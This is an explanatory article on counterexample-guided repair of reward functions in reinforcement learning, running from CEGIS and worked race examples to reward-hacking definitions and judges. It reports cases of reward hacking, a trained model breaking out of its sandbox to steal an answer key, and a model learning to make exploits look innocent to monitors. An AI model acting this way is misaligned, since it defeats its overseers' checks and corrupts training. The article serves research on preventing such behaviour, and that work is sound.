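# Counterexample-guided repair of reward functions in reinforcement learning

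## Reward functions, their loopholes and the counterexample-guided loop

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, and a person usually writes it. The reward function is a proxy for what that person wants, the true objective, which is rarely available as a formula. Agents often find behaviour that earns a high proxy reward but does badly on the true objective. A way of earning reward like this is a loophole, and an agent's use of it is reward hacking.

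Counterexample-guided repair finds and closes loopholes in reward functions. A designer proposes a reward, trains an agent on it, searches for a situation in which the agent scores well by behaving wrongly, changes the reward so that this behaviour no longer scores well, and repeats the process. The loop comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications.

### Policies, returns and misspecification

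Researchers usually model the agent's situation mathematically as a Markov decision process, which Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write as a tuple $(S, A, \Omega, \gamma, p_0, r)$. $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. The dynamics $\Omega$ give the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action (this is what "Markov" means). The start state comes from the distribution $p_0$, and $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

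A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it from a start state produces a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

$$r(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $H$ is the number of steps allowed. Because chance enters into both the environment and the policy, the quantity an agent tries to maximise is the expected return, $J_r(\pi)$.

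Now let $r$ be the true objective, treated as a reward function that nobody can observe, and let $\hat r$ be the proxy. Write $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ for a policy that is best under the proxy and $\pi^*_r$ for one that is best under the true objective. The proxy is misspecified when

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r),$$

that is, when the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the best policy for the true objective.

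This definition compares policies, not reward values. Doubling every reward makes no difference because the same policies still rank highest. A proxy can be wrong about thousands of transitions without harm if no good policy passes through them, but an error on a single transition can do serious harm if the agent can repeat it indefinitely. Misspecification also depends on the environment, so a proxy that is sound on one road layout may fail on another.

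### Two documented loopholes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in a traffic simulator where cars merge from an on-ramp onto a highway. The agents were rewarded for high average velocity, as a proxy for the true objective of a short average commute. Some invented figures show how the two can conflict. Suppose nine cars travel on the highway at 30 metres a second and one waits on the ramp. If the waiting car merges and everyone slows to 25, the average velocity is 25. If it stays on the ramp for good, the other nine keep their speed and the average is 27, so blocking the ramp scores higher. Over a three-kilometre trip, merging gives all ten drivers a journey of two minutes, while blocking shortens the journey by twenty seconds for nine of them and prevents the tenth from ever arriving.

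Only some of the trained agents did this. Small neural networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars slightly, while larger networks trained on the same proxy stopped the car on the ramp. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a later study of reward hacking that reuses this environment, describes the same outcome, in which the true reward falls endlessly while the cars on the ramp wait. Misspecification is defined in terms of the best policy, which a weak agent may never get near. A designer who tests with a small network can therefore approve a reward function with a loophole that a larger network will find.

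Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies across four environments. Five led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those the drop came as a sudden change of behaviour as the network grew. Their traffic proxies were flawed in different ways. One measured the wrong quantity (velocity instead of commute time), one covered too small an area (velocity only near the merge), and two gave a legitimate penalty too little weight. Underpenalising lane changes produced misaligned behaviour but underpenalising acceleration did not, a difference that seems hard to predict from the formulas without training an agent.

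The other standard case is a boat race in the computer game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) describes an agent trained on this game, which awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, but the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could score highly without completing the course. DeepMind (2020) classes the fault as one of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps to make learning easier. Here the extra rewards changed the best policy to going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

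### Repair by hand

The usual response to such a discovery is to edit the reward and train again. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who had published on reinforcement learning for driving how they had designed their reward functions. Researchers behind eight publications answered, and all eight had used some version of the same procedure: write down a weighted sum of terms, train, watch the result, then adjust the weights or terms until the agent drove satisfactorily. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

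Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature. They suspect this is due to trial and error, since a designer who sees the car circling will fix the reward function. But trial and error only catches problems the designer happens to see. The same researchers compared two simple trajectories, one in which the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine published reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

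Booth and colleagues then observed 30 experts designing rewards for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy departed from the task. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to experts rating how good each situation was on its own, whereas the agent maximises the total reward. For example, an expert might reward being "hungry but not thirsty" to encourage the agent to drink first. If that reward is as large as the one for being fed, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

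In the same study, 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward, tuning it to one learning algorithm or one choice of settings when another reward would have worked better across a wider range. In a separate computational experiment on thousands of candidate rewards for this grid world, the ranking of rewards under one training setup was largely uncorrelated with their ranking under another. This matters for repair because a reward that has stopped misfiring in the designer's own runs may misfire in someone else's. The manual practice also doesn't require the designer to recheck old failures after a new edit, and it ends when the designer is satisfied.

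Repairing reward functions by hand has become harder now that companies train language models on great numbers of reinforcement-learning environments, where the reward often comes from a grader, a piece of code that checks the model's work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that environments vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. By that spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its production mix for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. To measure the danger, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately trained a model on 80 hackable environments in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its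 sandbox and attacked outside infrastructure to steal an answer key, which it never did before that training. Anthropic does not regard cheating in training as the sole cause of misalignment, but it added in September that such cheating becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

### Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis

Program synthesis has an automated version of propose, test and revise, and its parts have exact definitions. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, introduced a language called SKETCH in which a programmer writes the outline of a fast program and leaves holes where the fiddly constants go. The programmer also supplies a specification, typically a slow version that is plainly correct. The compiler's job is to fill the holes so that the two always agree. With $c$ for the contents of the holes, $x$ for an input, $S$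 for the sketch and $P$ for the specification, the problem is

$$\exists c \;\; \forall x : \; P(x) = S(x, c).$$

The "for all" is what makes this hard, because even a simple sketch may have billions of possible inputs. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, replaces "all inputs" with a short list that grows as needed:

1. Put one random input on the list.
2. Find hole contents that make the sketch correct on every listed input. If there are none, the sketch cannot be completed.
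3. Search for an input on which the completed sketch and the specification differ. If there is none, the program is finished.
4. Add the failing input to the list and return to step 2.

Solar-Lezama and colleagues used two SAT solvers for steps 2 and 3. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

A small example shows how the counterexample-guided loop works. In the introductory example of *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012), the task is to find a constant that makes `x * ??` equal to `x + x`. A slightly larger variant has three unknown constants, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which must satisfy $ax^2 + bx + c = x + x$ for every whole number $x$ from 0 to 7. Each constant is itself a whole number from 0 to 7, so there are 512 candidates. Suppose the first input, chosen at random, is 0.

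| Round | Listed inputs | Candidates that fit them | Candidate chosen | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 64 (those with $c = 0$) | $3x^2 + x$ | Fails at $x = 1$: gives 4, should be 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 3 (also $a + b = 2$) | $x^2 + x$ | Fails at $x = 2$: gives 6, should be 4 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | $2x$ | No failing input exists |

Each failure rules out far more than the candidate that produced it. The input 1, for example, exposed one bad formula and ruled out sixty others. Every new candidate must fit the whole list, so no failure can return, a guarantee that hand-editing lacks.

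How many rounds a real problem takes is an empirical question. Solar-Lezama's working hypothesis is that, for most sketches, a small set of inputs covering the ordinary case and the corner cases is enough to determine the answer. This held up well in practice, with some exceptions. When the 2006 system filled in the lookup tables of the AES encryption standard, which had 32,768 unknown bits, each input determined only a few table entries, and the loop ran 655 times in about an hour. A sketch that did addition purely by table lookup needed every possible input. The loop must still end if there are finitely many inputs, because none can appear twice. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, point out that termination is not guaranteed in general for an infinite class of candidates.

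### Verifiers and falsifiers

The table's last line depends on the word "exists". The checker in step 3 was a verifier, a search tool that finds a counterexample whenever there is one, so if it finds none, the program is proved correct. The proof covers only the problem given to the tool. SKETCH checks inputs up to a stated bound, and the programmer has to argue by hand that the program is correct beyond it.

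A falsifier can find counterexamples but cannot prove that there are none. Random testing is the simplest kind. The loop runs just as well with a falsifier in place of the verifier, and Solar-Lezama considers it an advantage of the design that step 3 can use incomplete but highly scalable methods such as automated test generation. Any counterexamples found are still genuine, but finding none no longer proves that the program is correct. If the checker in the example had tried only 0 and 1, it would have accepted $x^2 + x$ in round 2, and the loop would have stopped with a wrong program.

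Proving that a trained agent in a detailed simulator meets a stated requirement is usually infeasible. The available tools, such as S-TaLiRo and Breach, typically work as falsifiers, searching simulations of control systems for violations of the requirement. When a repair loop built on such a tool ends, the search has found no further violations, so the safety of the resulting reward function depends on how good that search was.

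## How the loop changes when the thing repaired is a reward

SKETCH fills the holes in a program so that the program gives the right output for every input. Reward repair has the same structure, but a reward function has no right output to compare against. A designer can judge it only by the behaviour of agents that maximise it, so the formal problem statement must include those agents.

### The problem and its parts

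Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the class of reward functions the designer is willing to use, for example all weighted sums of six driving features. Let $E$ be the set of configurations and $\varphi$ the requirement on behaviour. For a reward $R$ and a configuration $e$, write

$$\Pi_\varepsilon(R, e) = \{\pi : J_R(\pi, e) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi', e) - \varepsilon\}$$

for the near-optimal policies, meaning those whose expected return in $e$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Reward repair then asks for an $R$ that satisfies

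$$\exists R \in \mathcal{R} \;\; \forall e \in E \;\; \forall \pi \in \Pi_\varepsilon(R, e) : \; (\pi, e) \models \varphi,$$

where the last part means that $\pi$, run in $e$, meets the requirement. Compared with the SKETCH problem there is a second "for all", and it ranges over the solutions of an optimisation problem.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is needed because training rarely finds the exact best policy. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the statement covers no policy that training will produce, and if it is too large, it includes policies that score badly even on $R$, so no reward can pass. The requirement must also include the task, because if $\varphi$ is only "never crash", a reward for staying parked satisfies it. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, use counterexamples to adjust the weights of a reward learned from demonstrations. They say the main difference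 from CEGIS is that their result has to perform well as well as be safe.

In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) set the weaker goal of finding a reward whose trained policy meets every requirement. This goal covers only the policy their algorithm returns, and they note that they only check that policy empirically, though ideally they would verify it.

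*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes ordinary reward design as an iterative process. The designer picks a few environments and writes reward weights that work in them. When those weights fail in another environment, the designer adds it to the set and redesigns the reward. This is CEGIS with a person in the loop.

| Part of the loop | Program synthesis | Reward repair |
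|---|---|---|
| Synthesiser | A solver that fills the holes | A designer, optimiser or language model that proposes a reward |
| Candidate | The completed sketch | The reward function $R$ |
| Checker | A solver that compares sketch and specification | Training, then a search over configurations, then a judgement of the behaviour |
| Counterexample | An input where the two differ | A configuration and a behaviour in it that $R$ favours and $\varphi$ rejects |
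| Counterexample set | A list of inputs | A list of configurations with the offending trajectories |

He and Dragan assume that some setting of the weights produces the desired behaviour in every environment. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains no reward that does this, the loop cannot find one, however good the search.

### Every new candidate needs a training run

Checking a completed sketch on one input only requires running a short program, but an agent has to be trained on a reward before there is any behaviour to check. *ROOT* (2026), a system in which language models write reward code for robots, trains a policy from scratch for every candidate, and its budget is a number of attempts, including failed ones. The AES sketch took 655 rounds in about an hour. If each round needed an hour of training, the same number of rounds would take almost four weeks.

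*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average reward candidate from its language-model pipeline fails, and that finding a good one therefore takes several runs of the whole process.

Rechecking an old counterexample can be much cheaper, because the return of a recorded trajectory is only a sum. Suppose the list holds a bad trajectory $\tau^-$ and the designer also has a recording $\tau^+$ of acceptable behaviour in the same configuration. In an environment without chance, if a new reward gives

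$$R(\tau^+) > R(\tau^-) + \varepsilon,$$

then $\tau^-$ is no longer near-optimal, and establishing this took no training at all. The inequality rules out only the recorded trajectory, though. A slightly different version of the same trick may still pay, and finding that out takes another training run.

A solver that has to satisfy all such inequalities cannot reintroduce an old failure, but a language model can. *AutoCedar* (2026) draws this contrast for a system in which a language model writes access-control rules and a verifier checks them. A loop that uses a language model to write rewards therefore has to recheck every inequality after each edit.

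### Training can miss a loophole, or fail for other reasons

The checker in reward repair tries only some of the configurations and, for each reward, only one or a few of the near-optimal policies, so it can miss failures. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments, small networks learned to merge, while larger ones trained on the same reward learned to block the ramp. Even a complete proof that one trained policy is safe would leave the other near-optimal policies unexamined.

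Agents also usually train on many configurations at once and maximise the average return. A policy can be near-optimal on average but far from optimal in a rare configuration, so a search that uses only average scores will miss that failure.

The opposite mistake is to blame the reward for a failure of training. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to balance a pole on a cart, then varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. The controller failed its requirement in 38 of 1,000 sampled configurations. The reward penalised the cart for straying more than 2.4 metres and the pole for tilting more than 12 degrees, and the requirement used only slightly different thresholds. Rewriting the reward would probably not have helped, because the controller was doing badly on the existing reward too.

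Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, found a different sort of failure in a simulated lunar lander. Some landings earned more than 200 points, which counts as success, but touched down further from the target than the requirement allowed. These failures look much more like a fault in the reward. One way to tell is to compare the returns of trajectories from the same starting state. The reward is at fault if the failing trajectory outscores every acceptable one that anyone can find, but if an acceptable one scores clearly higher, the agent has not learned well enough.

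### There is usually no full specification

SKETCH uses a plainly correct program as its specification, but a reward designer rarely has anything like that. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses language models to write rewards for a racing game. It defines the problem as finding a reward whose trained policy maximises a fitness function $F$, but assumes that $F$ is unavailable during the search. *ROOT* uses a model that compares videos of the trained robot with the user's description and lists how the behaviour still differs. He and Dragan rely on the designer because, they argue, hard constraints are often incomplete or difficult to specify.

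When engineers do write $\varphi$ as a formula, it normally covers only part of what they want. *RLRom* (Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang, 2025) warns that a trained agent may satisfy formal requirements through unexpected and often undesirable strategies. So $\varphi$ can have loopholes of its own, and a loop that ends successfully shows at most that the reward is as good as $\varphi$. How good $\varphi$ is depends on who or what judges the behaviour.

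### A worked race

An invented race, similar to CoastRunners, shows how a repair can pass its own check and still be wrong. The designer wants the boat to finish quickly. The boat earns 1 point at each of five checkpoints and 10 for finishing, with no discounting. The direct route takes 20 steps, and the race stops after 80.

The direct route scores $5 + 10 = 15$, but one checkpoint reappears every 4 steps. In the first counterexample, the boat circles that checkpoint for 60 steps, collecting 15 extra points, then races to the finish in the remaining 20 steps for a total of 30.

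Suppose the designer responds by adding a penalty of 0.3 per step. The direct route now scores $15 - 0.3 \times 20 = 9$, and circling first scores $30 - 0.3 \times 80 = 6$. The penalty closes the loophole in this configuration, and a new agent trained on the repaired reward should go straight home.

In another configuration the checkpoint reappears every 3 steps. Sixty steps of circling now yield 20 extra points, for a total of $35 - 24 = 11$, which beats 9 and gives a new counterexample. Each lap earns 1 point and the penalty takes away 0.3 for each step, so a four-step lap loses 0.2 points and a three-step lap gains 0.1. The penalty made circling slightly unprofitable at the one interval the designer had seen, but it didn't remove the reason for circling.

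Raising the penalty to fix one configuration can break another. If some configurations have a two-step interval, the penalty must be at least 0.5 per step to stop circling from earning a net reward. But suppose others have a course of 40 steps, and that hitting a wall ends the race. With a penalty of 0.5, finishing the long course scores $15 - 20 = -5$, while crashing on the first step scores $-0.5$. Any penalty small enough to make finishing the long course score higher than crashing still gives circling a net reward at the two-step interval. No reward in this class works in both configurations, so a loop that only tunes the penalty cannot succeed.

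Rewarding each checkpoint only once closes the loophole in every configuration. Checkpoints can then contribute at most 5 points whatever the interval, so there is no need to search over intervals. Without a step penalty, a boat could still circle for 60 steps before finishing and score 15, the same as by the direct route. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the direct route scores 14.8 and circling first scores 14.2, while the long course is still well worth finishing. Because this gap is small, the formal guarantee is useful only if training gets to less than 0.6 from the best score.

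This repair needed a larger class of reward functions. Whether a checkpoint has already given its reward depends on earlier events, so either the state or the reward function must include a record of them. One way to do this is with a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks progress through the task and assigns rewards to transitions between its states.

After the first counterexample, the 0.3 penalty and the once-only reward rule both fitted everything on the list, so the list could not be used to distinguish a repair of one instance from a repair of the whole class. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) makes the same point with a robot whose designer tests it only where there is no lava. In those tests, a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so passing them does not show which one the designer meant. A designer can learn more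 by asking why the behaviour was rewarded. In the race, the cause was a reward the boat could collect repeatedly, and the four-step interval was incidental.

### Repairing the policy instead

Another response to a counterexample is to correct the trained agent and leave the reward unchanged. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta first search for failures with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how close each configuration comes to a violation and uses that model to choose which configuration to simulate next. They then train a helper policy from states just before each failure, and adjust the original policy towards the helper's actions near those states. The original policy should change little elsewhere.

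In the experiments, this worked well and took little training. For a simulated two-legged walker, a comparison policy trained from scratch with a penalty for violations, a simple form of reward repair, had 45 failures. Adding the known failure cases to the training data still left 41 after 8 million steps. The patched policy had none after 2.8 million steps for the helper and 20,000 for the update. The patched cart-pole and lander policies also had none. The pendulum result is unclear because the text reports no remaining counterexamples but the results table lists 89.

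*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes a more formal version, without experiments. Its counterexamples are start states from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. The repair step maximises the original return subject to the constraint that the policy behaves safely from every counterexample found so far. Simulating each trajectory to check this would be slow, so the method trains a safety critic, a network that predicts the smallest safety margin the agent will encounter from a given state. The method repairs the critic along with the policy, because a critic that wrongly predicts that a known counterexample is safe cannot help to remove it.

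Neither method changes the reward, as Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta state explicitly of theirs. In their toy grid example, the route they give as optimal from one start position crosses a forbidden cell. Their patched policy steps around the cell, but the forbidden route is still optimal under the reward, so a new agent trained on that reward has no reason to avoid it. Their method does contain a repaired reward, since the helper trains on the original reward plus a weighted safety score. They use that score to correct the policy but do not add it to the reward for later training. Boetius and Leue see a related danger inside their loop. If the critic forgets old counterexamples, the policy may revert to its initial parameters.

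In the race, a policy patch would teach one boat to stop circling, but the original reward would still give 30 for circling and 15 for racing. The next training run, perhaps with a larger network, would have the same incentive. This matters a great deal for an environment that many models will train in, but little if a company freezes one controller and ships it. Policy repair is the right tool when the reward was sound and the agent undertrained. Reward repair doesn't change the behavior of existing agents until somebody retrains them.

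Other methods use counterexamples to change the training scenarios. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) searches for encounters in which a simulated ship breaks the traffic rules and adds them to the training pool. The pool has a fixed size and drops its oldest scenarios first, so unlike a CEGIS list it can lose a counterexample. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a falsifier as the agent's opponent during training, and counts not having to tune the reward as an advantage. More practice on hard cases helps an agent that fails for lack of experience, but if the reward favors the failure, the same practice may teach the agent to exploit the reward more reliably.

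### Falsifiers and automatic reward repair

No published system appears to connect S-TaLiRo or Breach to automatic repair of a reward. Several come close, each with a different piece missing.

In the nearest complete workflow, people carry out the repair step. In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to drive in the video game *Mario Kart*, recorded 100 runs and checked them against temporal-logic rules with a tool called TeLEx. Only 8% of the runs obeyed the rule about staying on the track. The designers raised the penalty for long stretches off the track and added one for speeding. These changes conflicted with an existing penalty on lap time, so the designers relaxed that penalty too. After retraining, 99% of the runs obeyed the track rule, and compliance with the speed limit rose from 30% to 83%. The worst violation of the track rule remained as severe, with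 a robustness of −19. All the runs used the same track and conditions and differed only through randomness in the policy, so the 99% describes a single configuration.

Puranic and colleagues use Breach to score human demonstrations against temporal-logic requirements and infer a reward from the scores. They do not use it to search for failures of the trained policy. Donzé, who wrote Breach, is also an author of *RLRom*, a tool that can add robustness values to a reward. With RLRom, the designer decides what to revise after watching the agent, and more advanced simulation-based testing in the style of Breach is still only planned. A follow-up, *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), adds reward machines driven by temporal-logic events. People also design these machines by hand.

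Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, do automate the change to the reward. Their system, Reintrainer, alternates between training a policy and checking it with formal verifiers for neural networks. It measures how far the policy is from satisfying each property, uses that measurement to adjust the rewards in the next round, and stops once the verifier has proved every property and training has converged. The proof applies to the final policy. Yang and colleagues also argue that their adjustments do not change which policy is optimal. If so, the adjustments can guide training towards a safe policy but cannot close a loophole as the formal statement defines it, because an optimal policy that violates the requirement would still be optimal after the adjustment.

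VERIFAI can run the searches needed for both halves of the loop. Dreossi and colleagues used its falsifier to find failures of a trained controller and then, with the objective reversed, to find training settings under which a controller succeeds. The second search could in principle tune reward weights, but they used it to tune the training algorithm and the amount of training data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do repair the reward automatically, but they use preferences between trajectories as evidence and don't use a falsifier.

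## Deciding whether a behaviour is a counterexample

A repair loop needs a person or some other check to judge whether each suspicious run its search finds is a counterexample. The reward under repair cannot be used for this, because it gives a high score to behaviour such as a boat circling a checkpoint, which anyone watching can see is wrong.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a version of this for language models trained with a grader that awards 1 or 0. Suppose the grader accepts every correct answer and perhaps some wrong ones. The training log, which contains prompts, answers, rewards and gradients, has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are hacks. An alarm computed from the log alone will therefore go off equally often with or without hacks. To do better, a judge must use information about the task that isn't built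 into the grader.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that it ranks the wrong way round:

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi) > J_{\hat r}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_r(\pi) < J_r(\pi').$$

Neither policy has to be optimal. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict condition, which hardly any useful proxy meets, because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through.

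*Correlated Proxies* defines hacking relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true objective over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This excludes cases such as the true objective with its sign flipped. Hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true objective, $J_r(\pi) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The proxy is hackable if at least one of its optimal policies does so.

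The definitions can disagree, as in Skalse and colleagues' example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true objective is the number of rooms cleaned, but the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true objective ranks them the other way, so the proxy is hackable under the pairwise definition.

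Under the reference-policy definition, whether a behaviour is a counterexample depends on which robot is being replaced. Suppose each day's plan is one action, and the old robot cleans the attic on half of all days and otherwise does nothing. It averages half a room a day, and its proxy and true rewards are perfectly correlated. Any new robot that maximises the proxy cleans at least the attic every day, so it does better than the old one and no hacking occurs. If the old robot instead cleaned all three rooms of the house on half of all days, the correlation would still be perfect, but the average would be 1.5 rooms. A new robot that cleaned only the attic every day would do worse than that, so the same proxy would be hackable.

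Neither definition is ideal for a repair loop. The pairwise one would keep the loop running almost forever, and the other lets it stop as soon as the agent matches the reference policy, which may be poor. In the pandemic-control environment of *Correlated Proxies*, the reference policy scores −12.26 and a policy trained directly on the true reward scores −2.65. A repaired reward whose policy scored −12 would pass, even though that policy achieved almost none of the possible improvement. Both definitions also depend on $J_r$, which a judge can't observe and can only estimate.

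### Four kinds of judge

A partial formal requirement checks the recorded signals of a run, or the log of an agent's actions, and returns either pass or fail or a robustness value that measures by how much the run passes or fails. An engineer has to write the requirement, but each check then takes almost no effort. Such requirements typically err by leaving out a case. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records, and its visible score is the fraction of orders in its chosen scope that it has marked complete. Two rules detect an agent that drops unfinished orders from the scope or marks them complete without evidence. Neither rule covers an agent that adds easy extra orders, which can raise the score from 2 out of 4 to 4 out of 6 without any progress on the required orders.

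Causation is also a problem for rules about program code. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) points out that exploit code in a submission may never run, or may be unnecessary because the solution is correct. Failing a stricter grader is not conclusive either, since the failure may have an unrelated cause. The study confirms a hack only when a submission contains a known exploit, passes the leaky grader and fails the strict one. This reduces false alarms but misses hacks that use unlisted mechanisms.

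A human judge looks at two trajectories and says which is better, or that they are equally good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues pair a trajectory from the trained policy with one from a reference policy, so the person always compares two policies. Judging takes the person's time, and mistakes are most likely when the trajectories are close in quality. Their experiments simulated the person's answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better trajectory wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in true return. The simulated answer is right 95% of the time when the difference is 3, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.5.

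Real people also disagree about whether a behaviour is a hack. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), three software engineers labelled transcripts of coding agents. Their agreement on whether a transcript contained a hack was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A trusted reference policy can act as a judge without anyone observing the true return. *Correlated Proxies* proves a lower bound on how much a trained policy improves on the reference:

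$$\frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_r} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between true and proxy reward under the reference policy, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ are their standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's visits to states and actions depart from the reference's. For example, let $\rho = 0.8$. If the agent visits state-action pairs twice as often as the reference does, averaged over the agent's own visits, then $\chi^2 = 1$ and the gain in proxy reward has to exceed 0.6 standard deviations. If it visits them 101 times as often, then $\chi^2 = 100$ and the gain has to exceed 6 standard deviations.

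A positive bound rules out hacking, but the behaviour may or may not be hacking if the bound is negative. The method needs a reference policy and an estimate of $\rho$, which depends on the unobserved objective. It usually also needs a trained network to approximate $\chi^2$. Finally, it treats any behaviour that is unlike the reference policy as possible hacking, even if the behaviour is an improvement. Stopping forever on an on-ramp is very unlike human driving, but a much better way to merge might be too.

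A language-model judge takes a transcript and a description of the task, and returns either a label or a suspicion score, which someone has to turn into a decision by setting a threshold. It costs little per run and doesn't need a list of known loopholes. Its errors vary widely between studies.

### Why not train on the judge?

If a judge can tell good behaviour from bad, the designer could use the judge as the reward, so repairing a separate reward until it agrees with the judge may seem pointless.

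The usual argument against training directly on formal requirements is that they are partial. For example, a parked car satisfies a rule against crashing. Many requirements are also sparse, giving one verdict at the end of a long run and so very little guidance about which actions to change. Human judges would have too many responses to label. In the coding experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), one training run produces 256 responses at each of 400 steps. At a minute each, a person would need more than 1,700 hours to label all 102,400, whereas a repair loop can use labels for only a few dozen.

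These replies are weak when the judge is a language model, which can score every response cheaply. But a model trained against a judge can learn to fool it. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let a response replace the function that tests it. They penalised responses flagged by either a larger language model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. They ran each set-up ten times, and in most runs the model still learned to exploit the loophole. In doing so, it learned some ways to evade detection, such as making an exploit look innocent to the judge.

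The most informative comparison is with artificial judges, which Wong and colleagues made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. These judges were 90% or 70% accurate, but their errors had no pattern to exploit. They matched or beat real judges of equal or higher accuracy. Among the real judges, too, accuracy before training was a poor guide to the results. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, two of the language models used as judges, both scored about 85% on a fixed test, but the small model solved 19.4% of problems after training against GLM 5.1 and 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. In three runs against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%.

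So the objection has some force, but only if the judge stays accurate under optimisation pressure. Wong and colleagues completely suppressed hacking in a biography-writing task by using a stronger judge and a lower threshold for flagging. They still conclude that monitoring cannot replace careful environment design.

Moya and colleagues show that correctly labelling only some of the accepted answers can be enough to reduce hacks and increase correct answers, provided the correction has a stronger effect than the flawed reward. This makes a resource-intensive judge more practical in training, though the guarantee assumes that its labels are correct.

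A repair loop also optimises against its judge, because it keeps changing the reward until the judge stops flagging counterexamples. This pressure is probably much weaker than the agent's pressure on the reward, since the agent never receives the judge's score and the loop queries the judge far less often.

### How accurate detectors are

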